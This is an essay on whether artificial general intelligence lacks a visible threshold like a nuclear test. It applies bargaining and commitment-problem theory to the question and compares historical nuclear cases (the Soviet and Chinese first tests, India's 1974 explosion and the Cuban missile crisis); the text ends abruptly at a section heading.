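# Why AGI has no visible threshold comparable to a nuclear test

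## Why a visible threshold matters for preventive war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Some international security analysts expect the first country that builds it to gain a large military and economic lead, and they ask whether a rival would use force to prevent this. They usually compare AGI to the nuclear bomb. Nuclear programmes produced events that other governments could name in advance and watch for, such as the enrichment of uranium to a certain level, a test explosion or the arrival of missiles at a launch site. Progress in AI seems to produce no similar events, and some of these analysts conclude that this makes war over AGI less likely. Others think it makes war more likely, or expect governments to find or invent their own events to watch for.

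Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what would count as AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, uses no common definition. In it, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says AGI must reason, learn and plan on its own across several domains, and she puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI, doubts that the term is much use, but predicts that a version confined to computer work will exist by the end of 2027 on almost any reasonable definition. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's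 introduction to RAND's work on the subject, calls AGI an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold".

### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is the use of force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike. Preventive attacks are puzzling because war destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful bargain should leave both sides better off than fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states sometimes miss that bargain. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the bargain later.

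In a simple example, two states, A and B, share a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, 100 in all. A war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take all the remaining income. Today A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so A can expect 60 from fighting (70 less the cost) and B can expect 20. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 70 to 30.

Now suppose that B will have a new weapon in a year and that the odds will then reverse. Nine years of income, 90, will be left. B will be able to expect 53 from a war (70 per cent of 90, less 10) and will accept no less in a settlement, so A can keep at most 37. Even if B gives up all of the first year's income, A ends with 47, which is less than the 60 it can expect from fighting today. A can't rely on a promise from B to stick to the 70–30 split, because next year B will gain by breaking it and no court will stop B.

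Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that this mechanism lies behind several explanations of war that look unrelated, and that a large, rapid shift in power sets it off. The speed of the shift matters a great deal. If B's odds improve by four percentage points a year for ten years instead of by forty points at once, the total shift is the same, but B's expected gain from a war never rises above about 21 in any year, because the income still to be won shrinks roughly as fast as B's chances grow. A can then hope for as much as 79 from a peaceful deal, compared with the 60 it could get by fighting.

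A threshold matters first because any sudden shift in power would occur there. The standard example is the acquisition of a nuclear weapon. The arithmetic of preventive war depends on how power shifts, which is a separate question from whether anyone can see the shift. Much of the confusion over AGI comes from conflating the two.

### Focal points and red lines

The idea that people can agree on some markers without discussing them comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A large share chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. That answer was correct only because each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and he thought that limits in war often worked the same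 way. Enemies can keep to a rule of no poison gas without ever discussing it. They would have to negotiate a rule that allowed a little gas in some places against some targets, because no one quantity stands out more than another.

A red line is a threshold that a state has said, openly or privately, it will enforce. Some red lines follow an existing focal point, such as a border or a river. Others rest on a manufactured focal point, a marker that stands out only because somebody declared or defined it.

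Governments use thresholds for three purposes, each with different requirements. To tell a rival what will provoke force, a government needs a line that the rival understands beforehand and can choose not to cross. To justify force to its citizens and allies, it needs an event that people without secret briefings or technical training can understand and, ideally, check. To decide when to warn, intelligence services need an early sign, which can be obscure and which the rival need not know they are looking for. A nuclear test is excellent public evidence but a poor warning, because the country that conducts it already has a working device. A purchase of unusual machine parts may be a very good warning but not enough to persuade a parliament.

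### When a rival's progress is hard to see

In the example of A and B, both knew exactly when the weapon would arrive. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied what happens without that knowledge. They assume that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a decision to invest in arms, whereas earlier theorists tended to attribute them to economic growth outside anyone's control. They conclude that peace prevails if the investment is perfectly transparent, because B knows that A would strike before the weapon was ready. B therefore does not build it, and A has no reason to attack.

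The result changes when A might miss the investment. B may then be tempted to finish the weapon in secret, so that A discovers it too late to undo the change. A knows this, so a lack of evidence no longer reassures it, and it may attack without conclusive proof that B is arming. With the earlier figures, waiting gives A 70 if B is not arming and 47 at best if it is, while war is worth 60 in both cases. A therefore does better to attack once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 43 per cent, and at that level it will be wrong more often than right. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that American inspectors later concluded Iraq had already given up.

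Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model proliferation as a programme that unfolds over time rather than a single hidden decision. One state works towards a bomb, advancing partly by luck, while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. If the two reach no deal, the observing state attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. The outcome depends heavily on chance, because neither side controls when a breakthrough comes or when the observer learns of it. Some programmes reach the bomb by surprise, while others lead to a crisis over suspected progress or a war against a programme that was not close. Bas and Coe compared the model with the historical record and found that a programme's progress, together with intelligence estimates of it, explains how most confrontations between would-be nuclear states and their potential attackers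 went.

In an online appendix to the article, Bas and Coe also prove that no war occurs in their model once the second state has the weapon. The first state then asks for a share equal to its new, lower chance of winning plus the damage a war would do to the second state, and the second state accepts. With the figures used above, that share is 30 plus 10, or 40 out of a stake of 100. By this logic, an explosion that proves the weapon exists comes too late for preventive war, however visible it is.

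Bas and Coe find that attempts to slow nuclear programmes or monitor them more closely may encourage proliferation. They also find that nonproliferation deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or believed to be near success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one has a reason to refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

The two models give different predictions for an AI programme whose progress outsiders cannot observe. In one, rivals attack when success seems imminent, so if they cannot judge when that is, they may keep waiting. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state attacks because it cannot tell how close its rival is. Which model is the better guide depends on whether leaders believe that a sudden shift in power is coming that they cannot see.

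### How red lines fail

A government that dislikes this uncertainty can try to draw a red line of its own. But in a doctoral thesis on international crises, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) argued that challengers often look for a way to gain as much as they can without crossing such a line. Two-thirds of the land grabs he recorded since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. He argued that red lines are vulnerable when they are arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, and later applied the theory to nuclear programmes in joint work with Nicholas Miller.

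An arbitrary line doesn't mark a natural break. A hypothetical limit of 5,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) is clear, but the 5,001st is no more dangerous than the one before it, and few governments would go to war over it. The challenger can therefore advance in steps too small to fight over, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A focal point gives some protection, because a state cannot cross a border or set off a nuclear explosion in small steps.

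A line drawn at a focal point can still be imprecise. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, described it as peaceful, and took many more years to field a usable weapon. If India had been told not to "acquire nuclear weapons", both sides would have had a reasonable case about whether it had done so. Even with decades of hindsight, scholars disagree about how far some nuclear programmes went. Christopher Way counts Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan among the states that pursued a bomb, while Philipp Bleek classifies them as only having explored one.

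Some red lines are precise but useless because nobody can check whether a state has crossed them. Warhead design needs little space, and a centrifuge plant gives off few signs that distant sensors can detect. Syria disguised a reactor as an ordinary building. A red line is also incomplete if it leaves another route to a bomb open, as when governments restrict reactors and plutonium separation but neglect uranium enrichment. A ban on testing has the same gap, since South Africa built a small arsenal without a full nuclear test.

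Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. A test is the easiest line to verify, but a country can build bombs without ever testing one. A line drawn earlier in the process covers more weapons programs, but it is harder to check and more likely to rest on an arbitrary number.

### The argument that AGI has no threshold

With this much in hand, the argument about AGI can go in steps.

1. A government will accept the costs of a preventive attack only if it can identify a point after which waiting becomes much more dangerous.
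2. AI advances through many small improvements, and no single one of them changes the balance of power very much.
3. The advance is uneven. Systems surpass people in some fields while they lag in others, so general ability has no date of arrival.
4. Companies do most of the leading work, in proprietary code and private computing centres, so a rival government would struggle to recognise a decisive step even if there were one.
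5. No moment therefore justifies an attack, and preventive war over AGI is less likely than the nuclear comparison suggests.

RAND's Michael Mazarr makes the fullest case for the second and third steps in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Mazarr sets a lower bar, requiring only that AI perform thousands of functions as well as people do, and in some cases far better. He expects it to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive at different times in different parts of the economy. He also thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for great intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even real advances would take years to add to a country's power, because people must validate discoveries and manufacture products. In his view,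 neither the United States nor China would face a moment at which the other gained an absolute advantage.

Mazarr argues against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. He and two colleagues had already objected that it offers no obvious threshold for an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raises the problem of salami slicing, which also affects nuclear red lines.

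Mazarr treats the lack of a threshold as calming, yet he and his colleagues also warned that it would produce intense scrutiny, misperception and a hair-trigger balance if countries threatened to sabotage each other. Both claims can be true because the lack of a threshold does little harm unless governments have promised to attack at a certain point. Once they have, every ambiguous sign might be the one that obliges them to act. The calming effect thus depends partly on restraint, and Mazarr accordingly wants the two countries to commit formally not to pre-empt each other's progress.

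Whether gradual change keeps the peace also depends on its speed. In the example of A and B, slow change kept the peace because it gave them years to adjust their bargain. A thousand small steps in six months would look like a jump to a government that needs six months to settle a policy. This is the weak point of the second step, and it remains even though engineers experience steady improvement. Mazarr does think the process will be drawn out, but he concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that all this could change if a single, profound threshold did emerge.

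Burdette and Demelash ask what would make leaders want to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use: the character of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Preventive war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. These conditions are close to Powell's large and rapid shift in power. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND repeated this finding when it published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

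They also judge war relatively more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates the idea that no one can recognise the threshold, because a country that already had AGI would know from its own experience what the last stages looked like and could watch for the same signs abroad. Even if the first country's arrival at AGI is nearly impossible to mark in advance, the second's might be rather easier.

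Fearon doubts that AGI would shift the balance of power as much as many suppose. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI will give no country a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, such a power could fall behind in AI and still make invading it suicidal, so it has less to fear from waiting. This reason to expect peace would hold even if AGI had a very clear threshold.

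### Ambiguity as the source of danger

Kreps agrees that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts and deployments, but draws the opposite conclusion. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and arm in response, and at some point it can seem rational to strike before falling further behind. With AI, the evidence that might reassure them is in datasets, proprietary code and private chip clusters, held by companies whose timetables differ from those of their governments. Kreps therefore considers the "pre-AGI zone", the uncertain period before AGI arrives, the most dangerous time. She would rather countries get through it quickly, and openly enough to follow one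 another's progress through published evaluations, computing scale and energy use.

Her reasoning fits Debs and Monteiro's account of hidden investment well, but her historical example fits it less well. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises occurred despite plenty of visible nuclear markers, which suggests that doubts about intentions were a large part of the cause. Neither superpower launched a preventive attack on the other, so the period is better evidence that ambiguity leads to crises than that it leads to preventive war.

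The remedy is also hard to achieve, because a race can discourage the openness that Kreps calls for. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

Still, Kreps has identified the weakest point in the argument from gradual progress. Her disagreement with Mazarr is largely about what leaders will believe. Leaders can tolerate not knowing exactly how far a rival has got if they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. But if they expect a sudden and permanent loss of position and can't see whether it is coming, they have a motive to attack preventively and no transparency to reassure them. Karl Mueller also argues, in the same collection, that fear that a rival is close to a disarming capability could prompt an attack even if the capability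 is a fantasy.

### Five tests for a marker

We can then check case by case whether AGI lacks a threshold and whether nuclear weapons had one, by asking five questions about each marker.

1. Was it visible? Outsiders must be able to detect it, and it matters who they are. A sign that only an intelligence service can read may support a warning and still be of little use for persuading allies.

2. Was it discrete? A marker with a clear before and after resists salami slicing. A number on a rising curve invites the question of why the line is there and not slightly higher.

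3. Did the parties agree on its meaning? Two governments can observe the same event and disagree about whether it is a weapon, a power source or a piece of advertising. A threat that rests on one side's reading alone may not deter the other.

4. Did it come early enough to act on? In the model of Bas and Coe, the chance for prevention is gone once the rival has the weapon. The marker must leave time to confirm the evidence, reach a decision and carry out an attack that would still make a difference.

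5. Was it tied to the danger? A marker can be easy to count and tell a government little about what the rival will be able to do, or wants to do. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, faults American policy on this score. He argues that a preference for tangible indicators drew attention away from Soviet goals in the Cold War, although those goals determined how much any imbalance in weapons mattered, and that the same preference later confused the search for limits on suspect nuclear programmes.

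## The first Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests, 1949 and 1964

A test explosion is the easiest step in a nuclear programme to detect from abroad. The blast pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Analysts thousands of kilometres away can usually tell them apart. An explosion in the open air also produces a very low-pitched sound, a burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse, and a cloud of radioactive debris that drifts across borders. The debris is the most informative. Splitting atoms leave behind lighter radioactive elements that decay at known rates, so a chemist can estimate from their proportions when the explosion happened. Traces of unspent fuel show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium.

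Satellites could later detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere by their double flash, which occurs because the fireball's shock wave briefly blocks its light. An American Vela satellite recorded a double flash in 1979, and experts still disagree about what caused it. Underground testing hides the flash and most of the debris, but it still shakes the ground, and seismometers abroad detected all of North Korea's tests.

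### The Soviet test

Much of this equipment did not exist in 1949. The United States had a detection system only because Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had ordered one in 1947. It relied mainly on aircraft with filters that trapped airborne dust. Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reconstructed how the system worked that autumn. The Soviet Union exploded its first device in Kazakhstan on 29 August. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians found radioactivity on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

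On 9 September the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, reported abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific to President Truman. According to Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Hillenkoetter was unsure of the cause but listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes. Over the next two weeks, American planes collected more samples, and Britain sent up its own planes after the Americans warned that the cloud would pass north of Scotland. The US Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, while a private laboratory and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos separately examined the debris. The air force concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

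Truman told the public about the explosion on 23 September. He said only that there was evidence that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." (Truman Library, 1949). He did not call it a bomb, give an exact date or explain how he knew. The announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had kept the test secret to avoid spurring the American weapons programme. They replied without admitting to a test and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. The world learned of the explosion because the American government had instruments in place to detect it and chose to announce it.

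The forecasts had been badly wrong. In 1948 and 1949 American intelligence named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet test, with mid-1950 as a remote possibility. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true only if measured from mid-1950. Some Americans argued in those years for attacking the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. At the time of the test, anyone who trusted the official estimate would have thought there were almost four years left to decide.

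Truman did not attack the Soviet Union after its 1949 test, but the test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. In purely military terms, the United States still had some opportunity for a preventive war, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. American intelligence didn't know this. In October 1949 the air force judged that Soviet bombers could deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home.

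### Misreading the Chinese programme

The United States watched China's nuclear programme more closely than the Soviet one and still misunderstood it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account from the declassified record. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, and Soviet help began to decline in 1959. China built its plants deep inland and gave them code names. Washington relied mostly on U-2 spy planes with Taiwanese pilots and on the CORONA satellites, which flew 24 successful missions between January 1961 and June 1963. One of the satellites photographed the Lop Nur test site in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognised what it was.

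Every earlier nuclear power had used plutonium in its first bomb, and American analysts assumed that China would too. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded plant at Baotou that made fuel components. The analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. China's first bomb instead used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans had been photographing since 1959. They judged that the building had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 enrichment stages needed for weapons-grade material. The plant produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964.

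The forecasts of a first test changed as follows. The explosion came on 16 October 1964.

| Date of estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably later, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest; late 1964 or 1965 if China met normal difficulties |
| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within the next six to eight months |

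The July 1963 estimate also warned that China could test at any time if it had a second reactor that the Americans had missed.

### Plans for an attack

In January 1963, President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that Kennedy considered the prospect of a Chinese bomb "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Bundy later dismissed that year's discussions as mere talk, but the documents that Burr and Richelson found include several pieces of real planning.

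In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China. The options included propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called open military force unrealistic. He warned of retaliation and escalation, and thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether China quickly backed down or a wider war broke out. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a nuclear China would become "more restrained".

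Planning continued without him, and the Pentagon asked for a conventional bombing plan, which the Joint Chiefs finished in December. It needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, had come to Washington in September to propose a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He had approved the failed landing by exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and wanted better intelligence before approving a similar operation. The CIA and Taiwan agreed to study the raid further.

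The most thorough study of an attack after Kennedy's death was Robert Johnson's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). Johnson, a State Department planner, had already argued that a nuclear China would remain cautious, since the United States could devastate it and it could do little in return. He thought the danger did not justify an attack that would bring serious political harm or high military risks. Bombing would delay the programme by perhaps four to five years, after which China would have rebuilt and Washington would have to decide whether to bomb again. Washington also could not be sure it had found all the plants. A team of a hundred saboteurs might damage a site but probably could not destroy it.

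Later discoveries strengthen this argument. The simplest version of the sabotage plan, a raid on Baotou alone, would have hit a plant that was not producing plutonium. In April 1964, Robert Johnson described Lanzhou as incomplete, three months after it began producing weapons material.

### The decision to let China test

In August 1964 satellite photographs of Lop Nur showed a tower and places for instruments. The CIA's estimate, later published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States, concluded that this was a test site and could be ready in about two months. But the analysts expected the explosion after the end of the year, because they thought China lacked the plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed. He doubted that China would put up a tower unless it was about to use it, and he had read agents' reports that Premier Zhou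 Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October.

On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they preferred to let China's test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the nuclear plants only if the United States and China were already fighting. The president agreed the same day. The advisers did not rule out joint action with Moscow, but when Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted.

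Washington then tried to make the explosion less impressive. On 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might test a device soon. According to a news report of the time, Realtime1960s' *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964), Rusk promised that the United States would know about any test and announce it. He added that having a first device was not the same as having a stockpile or modern delivery systems.

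Six days later the government discussed sending a U-2 over Lop Nur to find out more precisely when the test would come. McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA director's notes of the meeting, reports that Rusk opposed the flight partly because the date did not matter much to him. The CIA later said the flight was cancelled mainly because of the risk of an incident in the month before the presidential election. Even so, Rusk's view suggests that the government did not mean to use the test as a trigger, since it would then have wanted to know when the test was coming.

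When China exploded its device, eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect the electromagnetic pulse picked it up, and aircraft collected debris on more than thirty flights. Within days, chemists found that the bomb contained uranium. Officials were astonished and at first could not work out where China had got the uranium.

Burr and Richelson think the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme mainly because President Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China, a concern that also shaped his conduct in Vietnam. The Soviet refusals also mattered, and the election probably did too. Robert Johnson's studies gave the president good reason to think he could live with a Chinese bomb, although nobody knows how closely he read the summaries. When a congressman asked why the United States had not destroyed the programme, Rusk answered, as quoted in Time's *Red China: Start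 of the Chain*, "We considered this but decided against it."

Officials also disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) includes a Pentagon paper, written nine days before the test, which predicted that by 1980 any serious conflict with China would put up to 100 million American lives at risk. The State Department thought the first Chinese weapons would leave the balance of power in Asia largely unchanged. The test couldn't settle this disagreement, which was about what China would build and do over the next sixteen years.

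Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, was shocked by the explosion and demanded an attack on the Chinese plants before China could deliver a weapon, but he could not act without American help. Elsewhere in Asia there was no panic and even some pride. Rusk, who had worked to play the event down, was disappointed that the world did not condemn it more.

### India's peaceful explosion

The only dispute about India's 1974 test was over what it meant. On 18 May, India exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert. India itself announced the test, calling it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and saying it had no intention of making weapons.

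The phrase had a respectable history, though it sounds like a transparent excuse today. The United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and for extracting gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised other countries a share in any benefits. Because a device for digging a harbour can also destroy a city, the treaty forbade countries without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, but India had not signed it.

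Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, on condition that India used it peacefully. Canada regarded the test as a breach of trust and cut off nuclear cooperation. India replied that it had kept its word, because the device was not a weapon. Pakistan considered it a bomb and pressed on with its own programme. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who had led the project, said that it had been a bomb, but by then the admission made little practical difference. India tested again the following year and openly declared itself a nuclear power.

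A red line at "any nuclear explosion" would have avoided the dispute over the word "weapon". But a government still could not have learned from it whether India would build an arsenal, which is what a neighbour would most want to know before going to war.

### Why a test comes too late

Robert Johnson saw in April 1964 that an attack on China would be hard to justify at any date. Before a test, the United States would be bombing a country that had not yet shown it had a weapon, and after one, other governments would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power, as they had France. Once China had a stockpile, American bombers would also have to hit airfields and missile sites, not just the factories. Johnson considered whether new arms control treaties might provide a legal basis for force, but expected China to test before anyone could negotiate them.

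The threshold could be set earlier than the test, and China passed several possible ones in 1964. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January. Workers made the first nuclear components in April, carried out a full-scale rehearsal without a nuclear blast in June, and assembled a complete test device on 19 August, two months before the explosion. The most natural threshold was the uranium, because producing the material is one of the hardest parts of building a bomb, and it would have left nine months for action. But the United States did not know that China had reached it. American analysts learned only from the debris that the bomb used uranium, and a U-2 with an infrared camera did not confirm that Lanzhou was running until December. Bombing Lanzhou in September, when the president's advisers met, would probably not have stopped the first test, because the bomb's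 material had long since left the plant.

An even earlier threshold, such as the start of construction at Lanzhou in 1958, would have been easier to photograph but much less alarming, since years of work still lay ahead and the Americans doubted that the building was large enough. A president who attacked then would have been starting a war based on a guess about what was inside.

A test does not always end the possibility of prevention. Bas and Coe treat the acquisition of a weapon as a single step, but a country with one device, or five, is much weaker than a country with hundreds. American officials continued to suggest attacks after China's test in October 1964. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara raised the idea of bombing the Chinese plants if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam, and in 1965 navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden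 voyage. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear forces during border fighting in 1969, though historians are unsure whether it meant to carry out the threat. A war, a border clash or a new means of delivery prompted these later proposals and threats.

First nuclear tests have changed military budgets and diplomacy, but no government has gone to war because a rival carried one out, so they are a poor model for what would trigger a preventive attack. This weakens the claim that AGI is less likely to cause a war because it has no comparable test. Kennedy's officials were most interested in using force against China's nuclear program in 1963, the year before China's first test. They were relying on photographs of power lines and guarded buildings, and they were mistaken about what the buildings were for.

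## Missiles in Cuba, 1962

The United States came much closer to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba than over either the Soviet or the Chinese test. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow not to put offensive weapons on the island. In October an American spy plane found missile sites there, and Kennedy had to choose between bombing them before they were ready and getting the missiles out some other way. His red line had failed to deter the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but it helped end the crisis without a war.

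### The September warnings

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba grew quickly that summer. On 29 August a U-2 photographed eight sites for anti-aircraft missiles, while two Republican senators accused Kennedy of hiding a Soviet missile base from the public. Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba* (1962), which his press secretary read to reporters on 4 September, listed anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles, torpedo boats whose missiles could travel 15 miles, and about 3,500 military technicians among what Moscow had supplied. Kennedy said his government had found no organised combat force from the Soviet bloc, no Soviet bases, no breach of the treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo, no "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", and no other significant offensive capability. If any of these were present, he said, "the gravest issues would arise".

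Kennedy made the threat more direct on 13 September, in *The President's News Conference* (1962), saying that the United States would do whatever it had to to protect itself if Cuba became an offensive base "of significant capacity" for the Soviet Union. Two reporters asked where defence ended and offence began. Kennedy answered the first by citing missiles and bases, and told the second that the government would make military judgments as information came in. Moscow thus had one clear example of what he would not accept, but no general rule, and did not know how he would respond.

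Kennedy secretly taped the meetings at which his advisers drafted the first warning, and Naftali and Zelikow (2001) published the transcripts in *The Presidential Recordings*. Bundy called surface-to-surface missiles "the turning point". Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon was wary of the word "offensive", because people could argue that even tanks were offensive weapons. Kennedy removed a reference to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas, because he expected endless argument over what violated it. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wanted to tell Moscow specifically that missiles would bring a response. Rusk thought this would cause unwarranted panic, and preferred general language that would let the Soviets hold back without losing face. The final text mentioned missiles only in its list of things that were not in Cuba.

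McNamara worried about being held to any such statement. He predicted that the government would not be sure whether Cuba had a missile, whether it had a nuclear warhead, or whether the force was substantial. Members of Congress could then use the president's words to push him into action he had not planned. Bundy replied that, on a preliminary analysis, he felt the United States would not have to act even if Moscow put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

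### Whether Kennedy expected Moscow to comply

Theodore Sorensen, the aide who helped shorten the statement, told a conference in 1987 that Kennedy had drawn the line at a point he thought the Soviets had not reached and would not reach. Sorensen said the Americans might have drawn it at a hundred missiles if they had known that forty were on the way.

Much of the evidence supports him. Rusk and Bundy doubted on 4 September that Moscow would build a nuclear base in Cuba, and American intelligence agencies reached the same conclusion two weeks later. When the photographs arrived, Rusk said none of them had really believed the Soviets would go this far, according to a transcript from the John F. Kennedy Library.

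Robert Kennedy was an exception. He told the drafting meeting that the Soviets would very likely install missiles or a submarine base eventually, and he wanted a warning because he thought it would make this harder. He later wrote in a memoir that no official had suggested to the president that the build-up would include missiles, but the tape shows that he had suggested it himself. Part of the memoir survives as a newspaper extract in the CIA's files.

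The warning came too late to affect the original decision, because Khrushchev had approved the deployment months before and the missiles were already at sea. He could still have turned the ships round in secret, with little damage to his prestige. Instead, on 7 September, he also approved shipping short-range nuclear weapons, and four days later his government announced that the arms it was sending to Cuba were purely defensive.

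Meanwhile, the Americans were watching Cuba less closely. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China shot down another, flown from Taiwan, on 9 September. Rusk and Bundy then asked the CIA to reduce the risk of an incident over Cuba. Kennedy promised more surveillance at his news conference, but *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, a timeline from JFK: The Last Speech, records that the resulting restrictions left a gap of about five weeks in the photographic coverage.

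### What the photographs showed

A U-2 photographed the missiles in western Cuba on 14 October. Analysts studied the film the next day, and Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October. The photographs showed long objects on trailers, some launching equipment and rows of tents. In the transcripts in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), Kennedy asks how the analysts knew that these were medium-range missiles, and they answer that they went by the length.

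The pictures meant little to anyone else. According to his brother's memoir, Kennedy said one of the sites looked like a football field. When the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed enlargements to the United Nations Security Council on 25 October, they had printed labels and he had to explain them. But missiles and launchers were physical objects, and the evidence improved with every flight. The photographs of the Chinese plant at Baotou had left much more room for error.

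The film showed no nuclear warheads. The analysts told Kennedy that they had looked hard and found no sign of a storage site, and McNamara pointed out that there was not even a fence. He took this to mean that the missiles were not yet ready to fire. The first warheads had already reached Cuba on 4 October, and by 28 October all the warheads for the medium-range missiles and for a longer-range type were there, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The longer-range missiles never arrived, because the ships carrying them turned back.

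McNamara had predicted this uncertainty in September, but it hardly affected the decision. Kennedy and his advisers treated a missile of that range as a nuclear weapon whether or not they could see the warhead. In his televised *Address on the Buildup of Arms in Cuba* (1962), Kennedy said that the only possible purpose of the bases was to provide a nuclear strike capability.

### What counted as offensive

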